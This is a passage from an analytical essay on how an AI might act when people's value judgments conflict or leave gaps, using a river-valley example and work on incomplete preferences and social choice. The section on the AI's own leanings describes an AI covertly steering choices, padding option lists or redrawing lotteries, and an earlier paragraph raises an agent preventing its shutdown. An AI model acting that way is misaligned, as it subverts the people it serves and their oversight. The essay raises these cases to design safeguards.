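Small acts can have the same problem if the AI counts distant effects. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly changes other people's journeys, which can affect when they conceive and so who is born. Those people will later cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. If harming people is harder to justify than benefiting them, and causing harm is worse than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the usual moral constraints on doing harm. Rule (a) is stricter than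 those constraints because, under it, no benefit to one person can make up for a loss to another.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with impact penalties. In an environment where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, a strong penalty makes the agent do nothing, and a weak one lets it cause real damage. Better foresight makes this worse, because the agent can predict more of the changes its actions would cause.

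One response is to require only that nobody be worse off in expectation. A drive to the supermarket passes this test, since it is as likely to help any particular stranger as to harm them. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough to justify harm. They use a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a community considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more deaths among the patients. Everyone might be safer on average with this ambulance, yet they think it would be wrong to use it. That intuition may not apply to many other cases, because many people accept vaccination programmes that carry a tiny risk for each recipient. For everyday acts, then, applying rule (a) to expected outcomes is a plausible repair.

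It is less helpful when the AI cannot estimate the probabilities. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies a stricter test that does not require them. Under this test, one option is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every case that the chooser's assumptions allow. The paper's framework covers groups that have definite preferences only when their members agree. But the mixed scheme would fail this test if the AI could not rule out a future in which the scheme left the fishers at 3.

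Expected values do not resolve foreseeable conflicts either. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that in a group of billions, anything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would make things worse for someone. Two people with opposed convictions could be enough. Suppose one thinks a world where a powerful AI leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world with no such AI, and the other is a heretic who does not want to be punished. If the baseline is a world without the AI, every way of running the AI makes one of them worse off. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing, then doing nothing makes no one worse off, but it may be the only such option.

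Compensation could win over some objectors, but it requires bargaining with them, and it would not satisfy someone who would refuse any offer. The designer could also disregard preferences about how other people are treated. This would make many acts permissible again, but the designer would then be deciding which preferences count, and people disagree about that too.

### Which options are worth keeping open

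Rule (b) leaves the final choice to people, so it may seem less controversial. But to apply it, the AI needs some way to measure how open a future is.

A simple method is to count the states an agent could still reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises the agent for reducing that number compared with a baseline. Such a count gives the return of the fish the same importance as a new colour for the dam. The paper acknowledges that people often care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and it suggests adding weights. Those weights bring back the disagreement that rule (b) was meant to avoid, since the fishers would give the survival of the fish a high weight and the farmers might not.

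Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals that humans could attain, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. They define a person's power as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

For each possible goal $g$, the number $C_g$ measures how well the person could attain it, from 0 to 1, and delay lowers the value. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so two certain options are worth more than several unreliable ones with the same total probability. Someone who could choose with certainty among $k$ goals has a power of $\log_2 k$.

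The formula counts every goal on the list equally, so the result depends on how finely the list divides them. A farmer who could grow any of eight varieties of wheat with certainty gets $\log_2 8 = 3$ from wheat alone if the list contains each variety as a separate goal, but $\log_2 1 = 0$ if it contains only "grow wheat". Heitzig and Potham's main version requires a separate choice of goals, though they also propose a variant that does not.

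Keeping options open for one person can also reduce another person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase a simulated user's influence over future states in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander, walls and movable boxes. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so a better objective could avoid some of these losses.

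Heitzig and Potham take account of everyone and give extra weight to people with little power. They also require that moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one count as an improvement, but rule (a) would forbid such a transfer if the stronger person objected. Both approaches require a judgment about whose options matter most. Still, an AI can tell without exact weights that driving a fish to extinction closes off more options than repainting a dam, so rule (b) can be useful in extreme cases.

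### How much the defence can rescue

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want such an AI to give civilisation emergency first aid, but not to do humanity's work or choose its future. *Aligned to whom?*, a later restatement by the proposal's defenders, similarly describes an AI that solves enough problems to make a catastrophe unlikely. Where people disagree at the deepest level, the AI would look for principles that they still share. In the valley, for example, the groups might agree to hold a vote.

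On this view, an AI that leaves the valley alone acts correctly, because the choice of plan is not an emergency. This is a good answer for an AI whose only task is to prevent disasters, but not for one that already drives cars, manages a reservoir or advises millions of people, because its withdrawal from undecided choices would itself affect people.

Arbital also replies to the worry that people might agree on nothing. If a procedure for extrapolating people's wishes found no agreement even on avoiding death by paperclip machine, the procedure would probably be at fault, and its designers should rethink it. That is reasonable for survival, but in the valley the groups understand the plans, agree on two comparisons and want different things from the river. A designer who kept changing the procedure until they agreed might only be hiding the disagreement. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts,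 the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky would allow a search over a few procedures, but no procedure that forces people's wishes to agree, and he would have a person check the result.

He also found a weakness in his own rules. If large changes require wide agreement, so does replacing the rules, and people might never escape the programmers' first attempt. In the same essay, he therefore demoted the rules on blocking and steering. They could still be part of the AI's starting design only if they did not make that design too hard to change.

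When someone needs help, Arbital advises the AI to do more than leave things alone. Suppose two people ask for juice and the AI can bring only one kind. Bringing nothing would leave both thirsty, so the AI should choose a kind they both like. If there is none, Arbital suggests flipping a coin to decide which person gets a kind they like, and choosing one that the other can tolerate.

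## Picking any option that no clear judgment rules out

When Arbital's AI flips a coin over the juice, it acts without deciding whose thirst matters more. This suggests a general answer to the incompleteness objection, which is that an AI can act without filling the gaps in human value judgments. It can pick any undominated option, by lot or otherwise. In the valley, it could pick the dam, the wetland or the mixed scheme.

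### Acting without a complete ranking

Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options supports this view. An optimal option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option is one that no other option is better than. None of the five plans in the valley is optimal, so a rule that requires an optimal option forbids them all. If the AI needs only a maximal option, it always has one to choose, provided that the set of options is finite and the ranking is transitive. It can start from any plan and switch whenever there is another that everyone prefers. Because the ranking is transitive, it never returns to a plan it has left, so it eventually reaches a maximal one.

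Picking any option that no clear judgment rules out has an advantage over rule (a), which could leave the AI with no permitted option when the flood bank was about to collapse and the mixed scheme was impossible. Under the picking rule, the AI could choose either the dam or the wetland. It could not choose to do nothing, because all three groups prefer the wetland to the valley as it would be after the collapse.

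People with gaps in their own preferences also have to act. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in a different direction. The mule can set off towards either one. An observer who sees which way it is walking can predict where it will end up, but the mule has not discovered that hay is better than water. Petersen relies on a distinction between the choices an agent may make, those it must make and the one it actually makes.

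Defenders of incomplete preferences deny that such an agent is making a mistake. In a 1962 passage that Lederman (2023) quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, the economist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires a definite preference between every pair of options. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) describes someone torn between a free skiing holiday and a free beach holiday. An extra dollar for either trip would not settle the choice, and it seems reasonable to take either one.

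Picking gives up the protection against losses that rule (a) offered. An AI that picks the dam lowers the fishers' score from 4 to 1 without having to show that the gains to the farmers and the town justify the loss.

### Swaps that end in a loss

A series of permitted choices can leave the AI with a plan that everyone ranks below the one it started with. Suppose the AI has chosen the cheaper dam, and a contractor offers to replace it with the wetland. No clear judgment ranks the two, so the AI may accept. The contractor then offers to replace the wetland with the costlier dam. No clear judgment ranks those two either, so the AI may accept again, even though all three groups prefer the cheaper dam to the costlier one. Everyone would pay something to return to the cheaper dam, so the contractor could sell it back and begin again. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. Deciding each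 swap by a fair coin toss would not rule out this loss, because the AI would still accept both swaps a quarter of the time.

The AI could avoid this loss by refusing either swap. In a forcing money pump, an agent's preferences require every step, but here they only permit it. In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, Peterson (2015) argues that we should reject any theory that allows people to make choices they know in advance will lead to a sure loss.

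One repair, which Peterson attributes to the philosopher Nicolas Espinoza, is never to swap unless the new option is equally good or better. This stops the pump at the first step, but an AI would then keep whichever plan it started with, whether the dam or the wetland. Whoever sets the starting plan would largely decide the outcome, as with the choice of baseline for rule (a).

A less restrictive repair is for the AI never to take an option that is clearly worse than one it has already turned down. It could still swap the dam for the wetland, but it would then have to refuse the costlier dam.

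Petersen (not the Peterson just mentioned) develops this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent looks ahead at the courses of action still open to it and discards any that is worse than another, and any it judges equal to a discarded one. It then avoids those that were dominated at an earlier step and picks freely from the rest.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is "invulnerable", meaning it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The unanimity ordering meets this condition because it is transitive. The result extends to uncertain outcomes. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, this extension requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This restriction is unnecessary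 for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of the sequence.

These guarantees assume that the agent can foresee its options. Suppose the AI has turned down both the dam and the mixed scheme in favour of the wetland, and then learns that the ground cannot support a wetland. If only the costlier dam and the status quo are still available, each is clearly worse than something it refused, so a strict ban would forbid both. The AI would have to relax the ban and pick one. Petersen points out that an agent with a complete ranking can also learn too late that it has passed up something better, so gaps in the ranking don't cause every such loss.

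### Whether the gaps get filled anyway

Under this repair, an AI that has turned down the cheaper dam must later treat the wetland as better than the costlier dam, even though no clear judgment ranks those two. If enough choices have this effect, the AI might eventually behave as if it had a complete ranking that no human had approved. Petersen calls this process trammelling.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows from the start which choices it might face, because its later choices only carry out a plan that it picked freely. Unexpected choices do not cause trammelling either if they involve no new options. When new options do appear, the agent may have to favour one of two options that it cannot compare, as happens if the costlier dam turns up after the AI has given up the cheaper one. Even then, it can still pick freely among options that it cannot compare and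 that nothing else dominates. In the valley, these are the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme. The proofs about unexpected choices do not cover chance events.

Petersen also calculates a minimum amount of freedom that an agent keeps however many choices it faces. The minimum applies when the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The agent can then pick freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The valley has three classes: the two dams, the mixed scheme with the status quo, and the wetland alone. But one new option can make this sorting impossible. If a sixth plan would poison the river, everyone would rank it below the other five, so it would have to share a class with both the dams and the wetland, which cannot be compared with each other. The minimum would no longer apply, although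 the AI could still pick freely among the three undominated plans.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Petersen's results do not preserve the behavior that matters, because an agent that freely picks a plan at the start and then sticks to it will act from then on as if it had complete preferences. He was concerned with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in agents' preferences to make them indifferent to being shut down. Wentworth feared that an agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch might then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent this. Petersen added that an agent that picks B over A today might pick A from the same menu tomorrow, so its first pick does not reveal a preference for B.

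The valley's residents would probably rather the AI finished the wetland than reconsidered it every spring, so some consistency is welcome there. Wentworth's worry is more serious for an AI that makes thousands of separate decisions. Such an AI might pick differently each time, but Petersen's rule also allows it to pick in the same direction every time.

### Gambles over unranked plans

Picking runs into a different problem when the AI does not know what its choice will lead to. Suppose a fair coin will determine the result of each of these gambles:

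| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Farmers' expected score | Fishers' expected score | Town's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | dam | wetland | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Y | wetland | costlier dam | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |

If the coin lands heads, the comparison is between the dam and the wetland, and if it lands tails, between the wetland and the costlier dam. Both comparisons are gaps. An AI that compared the gambles one side of the coin at a time would therefore treat Y as permissible, even though all three groups have a higher expected score under X.

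The case for X does not depend on expected scores. Using them assumes that the numbers measure how each group weighs risks, which the deference principle has not needed so far. Both gambles give everyone a 50% chance of the wetland. The other 50% goes to the dam under X and to the costlier dam under Y, and everyone prefers the dam to the costlier one.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised this problem for a single person who prefers neither of two options, even after one of them is slightly improved. In Hare's example, as Doody presents it, a coin decides which of two closed boxes contains a skiing holiday and which contains a beach holiday, and someone then adds a dollar to one box. Hare asks whether the person must take the box with the dollar, and he develops two theories that give opposite answers.

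The first theory, Prospectism, considers every completion of the person's preferences. Each completion has a utility function $u$, from which one can calculate the expected utility of any gamble. If one gamble does better on every completion, the person must prefer it. For X and Y, the difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\text{dam}) + u(\text{wetland})\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\text{wetland}) + u(\text{costlier dam})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(\text{dam}) - u(\text{costlier dam})\big].$$

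The wetland cancels out, so its position in the ranking makes no difference. Every completion ranks the dam above the costlier dam, so Prospectism requires X.

Deferentialism instead lets people defer to the preferences they would have if better informed. Someone who had seen the coin land would have no preference between the two results, so they don't need one beforehand. Formally, the theory allows a different completion for each side of the coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI could use a completion that ranks the wetland above the dam, and if it lands tails, one that ranks the costlier dam above the wetland. Y then ranks higher whichever way the coin lands. No single completion could produce this result, because it would have to rank the wetland above the dam, the dam above the costlier dam, and the costlier dam above the wetland.

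Deferentialism is appealing because it lets an AI avoid a preference that it knows the facts would not support. But in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) doubt that people may always defer in this way. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all. It can be irrational to bet even if you know that, once you had seen how the coin landed, you would prefer one of the bets to not betting.

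Deferentialism also permits choices that look plainly unreasonable. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and often cannot say how many of one are worth how many of the other. Deferentialism allows her to refuse a fair coin flip that would win her 100 matchsticks or lose her one. She can evaluate the win using a completion that values each matchstick at 0.001, which makes the prize worth only 0.1, and evaluate the loss using one that values a matchstick at 0.999. She may therefore refuse an excellent bet that involves only matchsticks because she is unsure how to trade them for marbles.

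Hare cautiously favours Prospectism, which faces a different objection. Consider three gambles on the roll of a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | dam | wetland | costlier dam |
| Q | costlier dam | dam | wetland |
| R | wetland | costlier dam | dam |

P is clearly better than Q on a roll of 1 or 2 and is not clearly worse on any other roll. But Prospectism would require Q if every plan in Q became very slightly cheaper. Doody finds it implausible that rationality could forbid an option that cannot turn out worse and may turn out better.

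Francis and Gustafsson reply that a preference for such options would be cyclic, since the same reasoning implies that P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P. Doody can avoid the cycle by claiming only that people may choose these options, not that they must prefer them, but Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons would also support the preference. Prospectism looks like the better guide for an AI, although it still needs a separate fix for money pumps because it permits both the swap from the dam to the wetland and the swap from the wetland to the costlier dam.

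### The argument from equal chances

The case for X can also rest on stochastic dominance. This principle requires people to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as great a chance of a result at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a greater chance. The principle applies to X and Y because it should not matter which side of the coin produces which plan.

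Let Y* be Y with the sides of the coin reversed, so that heads gives the costlier dam and tails gives the wetland. X is better than Y* on heads and the same on tails. If people should be indifferent between Y and Y*, which offer the same plans with the same chances, they should also prefer X to Y.

A Deferentialist can escape by denying that people must be indifferent between Y and Y*. Francis and Gustafsson try to block this move by bringing in a third outcome that everyone can compare with the other two, such as a poisoned river. In that case, there is no gap to worry about, so it seems safe to say that swapping the poisoned river with another plan across two equally likely results makes no difference. Now consider a gamble with three equally likely results, written in order:

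1. costlier dam, wetland, poisoned river
2. poisoned river, wetland, costlier dam
3. wetland, poisoned river, costlier dam
4. wetland, costlier dam, poisoned river

Each line differs from the one before only by a swap that involves the poisoned river, so people should be indifferent between the first line and the last. Both lines end with the poisoned river, and removing that shared result leaves an even gamble between the costlier dam and the wetland, with the two plans in opposite places. People should therefore be indifferent between Y and Y*.

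The argument relies on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, which allows people to ignore a result that two gambles share. A Deferentialist could reject the sure-thing principle or insist that even swaps with the poisoned river can matter. Either move is a large concession to make in order to be allowed to choose Y.

The valley case has a more direct answer, because the gaps there come from disagreement between groups whose own rankings are complete. If gambles count as options, all three groups prefer X to Y, so the deference principle already requires the AI to prefer X too. The groups also agree that the coin is fair, so their agreement does not rest on conflicting beliefs, as it did in the sluice gate case. Y looked permissible only because the AI compared the plans without asking what people thought of the gambles. An AI that picks must therefore check that its whole course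 of action, including the risks, is undominated.

### A dominance argument against gaps

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue that options cannot be incomparable in value at all. A later version of the paper is called *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. The argument uses two principles:

- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
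- **Personal Good:** if one lottery gives some people better chances than another, in the sense of stochastic dominance, and gives everyone else equally good chances, then it is better overall.

Tarsney and colleagues begin with two people who might each become an artist or a banker. The same structure arises if an AI manages two valleys, each like the original, and must choose between two lotteries:

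| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | costlier dam in the first valley, wetland in the second | wetland in the first valley, costlier dam in the second |
| Matched | dam in both valleys | wetland in both valleys |

Every resident of both valleys has better chances under the matched lottery, which replaces a 50% chance of the costlier dam with a 50% chance of the cheaper one. The matched lottery is therefore better according to Personal Good. But people do not clearly prefer either of its outcomes to either outcome of the separate lottery. For example, building the dam in both valleys would disappoint fishers who could have had a wetland. If the lack of a clear preference means that neither outcome is better, Negative Dominance implies that the matched lottery is not better either.

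The two principles contradict each other only because the outcomes are incomparable. Someone who wants to keep both principles must therefore conclude that every outcome is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as any other, even when people disagree.

One way out is to reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because they care about how equal the actual outcome is as well as about people's chances. Others doubt that a lottery can be good for someone, since people gain nothing from how their lives might have gone. Tarsney and colleagues consider it more natural for a defender of gaps to reject Negative Dominance. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle: on every completion, some outcome of the better lottery must rank above some outcome of the other, but which outcomes these are may vary between completions. They also find that Personal Good and Negative Dominance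 conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when all the outcomes are comparable. At least one of the two principles must therefore have exceptions, which weakens the case against gaps.

Francis and Gustafsson give an everyday reason to reject Negative Dominance. Suppose one job offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and another is an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the gamble gives $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the first job on both counts. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results.

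Lederman is more reluctant to give up Negative Dominance. Suppose Mira has no preference among keeping her collection, trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. It would be odd if she had to prefer a coin flip between the two trades to keeping what she has, since she does not value gambling for its own sake. Lederman shows that Mira can keep Negative Dominance and still respect stochastic dominance, but she would have to give up the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles survive when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

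That position may be defensible for Mira, whose gaps lie within her own preferences. It is less plausible for the valleys, where every resident has a reason to prefer the matched lottery because it improves their own chances. Under the deference principle, a gap means only that people do not agree, and people who disagree about every outcome can still agree about a lottery. The principle therefore requires the AI to prefer the matched lottery and violate Negative Dominance. The AI can do this without taking a position on whether the plans are comparable in value.

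### The AI's own leanings and the use of lotteries

An AI with aims of its own could also exploit the permission to pick. The AI that wants electricity for its computers could manage 100 such valleys and pick the dam in every one. Each pick would be permissible, but the fishers would lose every time. Nobody could tell from a single choice whether the AI had picked arbitrarily or pursued its own interest. The AI may not need a hidden goal, since existing models already tend to favour one side when people are evenly split. The more decisions an AI makes, the more such a leaning would affect the world.

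A lottery can keep the AI's leaning out of the final choice if the AI does not control the draw. If each of the three undominated plans had an equal chance in each of ten valleys, the probability of ten dams would be $(1/3)^{10}$, or one in 59,049. An auditor who found ten dams would have good reason to suspect interference. A lottery also gives the fishers a real chance of getting the wetland.

An AI that writes the list of options can still influence the result. Suppose it proposes three versions of the dam, each slightly better for a different group, so that none dominates another. With the wetland and the mixed scheme, there are five undominated plans, and an equal lottery gives some version of the dam a 60% chance, up from 33% with only one version. The AI could also repeat the draw until its preferred plan came up. A designer would need to have someone other than the AI set the list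 and the odds before a single, binding draw.

Even an honest lottery can be a poor choice. An equal lottery over the three undominated plans gives the farmers an expected score of 5.33, the fishers 5 and the town 6.33. A lottery with a 49% chance of the dam and a 51% chance of the wetland gives them 5.41, 5.08 and 6.45. If the groups judge lotteries by their expected scores, they all prefer the second one. They also prefer it to the mixed scheme, which would therefore be dominated. But the fishers might reasonably dislike the risk and prefer the mixed scheme's certain 5, so the AI would have to ask them about the lottery as well as the plans.

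A fair draw also does not compensate the losers. If the choice is made only once and the fish die out, the fishers lose their livelihood even though they had a fair chance of getting the wetland. Equal odds can also give too much weight to unusual views. Once we count the new resident who reverses the farmers' ranking, all five plans are undominated. The costlier dam then has a 20% chance of being chosen, even though the farmers, the fishers and the town all prefer the cheaper one. The designer could lower that chance by basing each plan's odds on how many people want it, or how strongly they want it, but would then have to weigh people's preferences against each other.

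## Weighing people's preferences against each other

Picking between unranked options treats every such pair alike, however lopsided the disagreement. In the valley example, the fishers score the wetland five points above the status quo and the town scores it one point above, while the farmers score it one point below. The deference principle leaves the wetland and the status quo unranked, just as it does the dam and the wetland. An aggregation rule combines everyone's preferences into one ranking, so it can reflect how many people favour an option and, in some versions, how strongly.

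Aggregation also makes spoilers less powerful. Suppose the new resident reverses the farmers' ranking by giving each plan a score of 11 minus theirs. Under the deference principle, this one person's disagreement leaves no clear judgments. If the AI adds up scores instead, the dam still beats the costlier dam by 21 to 19 and the mixed scheme still beats the status quo by 22 to 18, even when the newcomer counts as much as a whole group. The sums also rank all the plans consistently, so an AI that follows them cannot make a series of swaps that ends with a plan it ranks below its first one.

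### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Applied to an AI, it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking must be complete and transitive, it must obey the independence axiom, and no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
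2. The AI's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone judges one gamble at least as good as another, the AI does too.

As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result, the AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

$$U(X) = \sum_i \theta_i\, u_i(X) + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \geq 0.$$

The weight $\theta_i$ determines how much person $i$ counts. The constant $\gamma$ makes no difference to the ranking.

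Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Let $V$ be the moral value of an outcome, with a value of 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two coin flips:

| Flip | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | coconuts for both |
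| Separate | apple for Ann, coconut for Bob | coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob |

Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in either flip, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both people are therefore indifferent between the flips, and by the third premise the flips are equally good. Setting their expected values equal gives

$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry}) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

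Multiplying by two shows that the value of both gifts together is the sum of their values when given separately. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so the value of her apple is her own utility for it multiplied by a fixed weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob's strawberry, so the value of both gifts is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

If the scores measure how each group weighs risks, no weighted sum can put the mixed scheme first in the valley. All three groups expect more from a lottery with a 49% chance of the dam and a 51% chance of the wetland than from the mixed scheme, so the lottery has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. The lottery's sum is an average of the sums for the dam and the wetland, so at least one of those two plans must also have a higher sum than the mixed scheme.

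The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that if an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal did anything other than add up people's utilities, it could make a choice that is worse for every member of the population. An AI that chose the mixed scheme over the lottery would be making such a choice, at least as the groups judge their prospects beforehand.

But the lottery will leave either the fishers or the farmers with a score of 1, so an egalitarian who cares about the actual outcome could reasonably prefer the mixed scheme and reject one of Harsanyi's premises. The proof depends on ignoring this concern, since it treats a coin flip in which Ann and Bob win or lose together as equal to one in which exactly one of them wins.

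### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises do not determine how much weight each person's preferences get. An AI that gave weight only to the farmers' preferences would satisfy them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With this principle, the AI must use the same utility scale for everyone. But the principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's. Harsanyi thought that a rational moral agent must at least act as if such comparisons were possible, much as a rational gambler must act as if every event had a probability.

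Even if well-being can be compared between people, the theorem might not support adding it up. Sen pointed out that the utilities in the theorem describe attitudes to risk and need not be proportional to how well people's lives go. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, whereas one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Total utility is higher under the equal split, although total well-being is the same. An AI that added up utilities reflecting people's caution about gambles would therefore also be adopting a view about inequality.

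The theorem also does not show that an AI must fill the gaps, because the second premise assumes that the AI's ranking is complete. Danan and colleagues drop this assumption and show that the AI can use a set of weighted sums, ranking one option above another only when it scores higher on every sum. If the set includes every possible combination of weights, the AI's ranking is no more complete than people's unanimous preferences. A narrower set fills some gaps and leaves others. In the valley, the dam has the highest total as long as a point for any group counts less than 1.75 times as much as a point for any other group. People who disagree about the exact weights might agree on that limit. The AI could then choose the dam even though it still could not rank the costlier dam against the mixed scheme.

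A different restriction applies when individuals are themselves undecided. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe each undecided person by a set of utility functions. They take the requirement that society must not endorse a comparison that nobody endorses and extend it to gambles. They prove that, under this requirement, if everyone agrees on at least one pair of outcomes, then for every way of choosing one function from each person's set, society must keep at least one weighted sum of the chosen functions. If all the valley's residents were undecided between the same two views of the river, the AI would have to remain undecided between them too. But where the farmers and fishers had firm preferences, it could still weigh those against each other.

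Adding up utilities can also conflict with unanimity when people hold different beliefs, as with the sluice gate that the farmers expect to stay shut and the fishers expect to stay open. Suppose each group is 90% sure that it is right. A group gains 10 points if the gate ends up as it hopes and loses 10 otherwise, and the gate costs each group 1 point. Each group expects to gain

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 - 1 = 7.$$

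Both groups therefore want the gate. But one group's gain always cancels the other's loss, so the total falls by 2 whether the gate stays shut or open. An AI that gave the groups equal weight would refuse to build it, whatever the AI believed about the gate. Danan and colleagues note that when people use their own probabilities, Harsanyi's result generally becomes an impossibility unless everyone shares the same beliefs. Refusing to build the gate seems right here, since at least one group is badly mistaken, but it violates the deference principle if shared preferences count even when they rest on conflicting beliefs.

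### Rules that disagree about the valley

The sum is only one way to combine preferences. Maximin chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. The Nash product multiplies together the groups' gains over a baseline, here the status quo, and excludes any plan under which a group loses. Majority rule compares plans in pairs and chooses the one that beats all the others, if there is one. The Borda count gives a plan one point for every plan that a group ranks below it, then adds up the points across groups.

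| Rule | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | dam | 20, against 16 for the mixed scheme and 14 for the wetland |
| Sum with the fishers' scores tripled | wetland | 32, against 26 for the mixed scheme and 22 for the dam |
| Maximin | mixed scheme | lowest score of 5, against 1 for the dam and the wetland |
| Nash product | mixed scheme | gains of 3, 1 and 3, with a product of 9 |
| Majority | dam | beats every other plan |
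| Borda | dam | 9, against 7 for the mixed scheme and 5 for the wetland |
| Borda without the costlier dam | tie | 6 each for the dam and the mixed scheme |

All these choices are undominated, so clear judgments cannot settle which rule to use. The groups would probably disagree about the rule for the same reasons they disagree about the plans. If the AI uses the sum, the farmers score 10 and the fishers score 1, while if it uses maximin, both score 5.

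The rules represent different ideas of fairness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how alignment methods combine human judgments, compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but with two people the Nash product is $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the first response and $3 \times 1 = 3$ for the second, so it favours broad approval. In the valley, using the Nash product leads the AI to accept a smaller total so that the fishers don't lose what they already have.

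### Scales and normalisation

Tripling the fishers' scores changes which plan has the highest total, but not what the fishers want. They would still rank the plans in the same order and make the same choices between gambles. If the AI relies on reported scores, the fishers also have a reason to exaggerate.

Under maximin, the fishers would do better to understate their scores. If they divided all their scores by ten, the lowest score would be 0.9 for the wetland, 0.5 for the mixed scheme and 0.1 for the dam, so the wetland would win. Under the Nash product, this rescaling wouldn't change the winner, because multiplying one group's scores by any positive number multiplies every plan's product by the same amount. However, the winner does depend on the baseline.

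A designer could try to remove arbitrary scales by normalising them, for instance by having the AI rescale each group's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 1. The dam then wins with 2.11, ahead of the mixed scheme with 1.50 and the wetland with 1.17. But suppose someone adds a sixth plan that would flood the farms and the town. The farmers and the town score it at −20 and the fishers at −1. Everyone ranks it last, but it stretches the farmers' and the town's scales, which shrinks the differences between their scores for the other plans. The wetland now wins with 2.53, against 2.33 for the mixed scheme and 2.20 for the dam. Whoever writes the list of options could therefore change the result by adding a plan that nobody wants.

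Another method gives everyone's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. This favours people with very narrow tastes. Suppose there are a million options. One person wants exactly one of them and considers the rest equally worthless, while each of the others likes half the options and dislikes the other half. After rescaling, the first person's favourite scores about 1,000 points above everything else, while the gap between a liked and a disliked option is only 2 points for each of the others. The first person could therefore outvote almost 500 of them.

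Better data would not necessarily reveal the right scales. Much of the training data for AI systems consists of choices between two responses, and Halpern and colleagues explain why such choices usually cannot identify the response with the highest total utility. Suppose one person in ten loves a response and always picks it. The other nine slightly prefer an alternative but choose inconsistently, each picking the first response about 44% of the time. The first response then wins half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though the responses' total utilities could be very different in the two populations.

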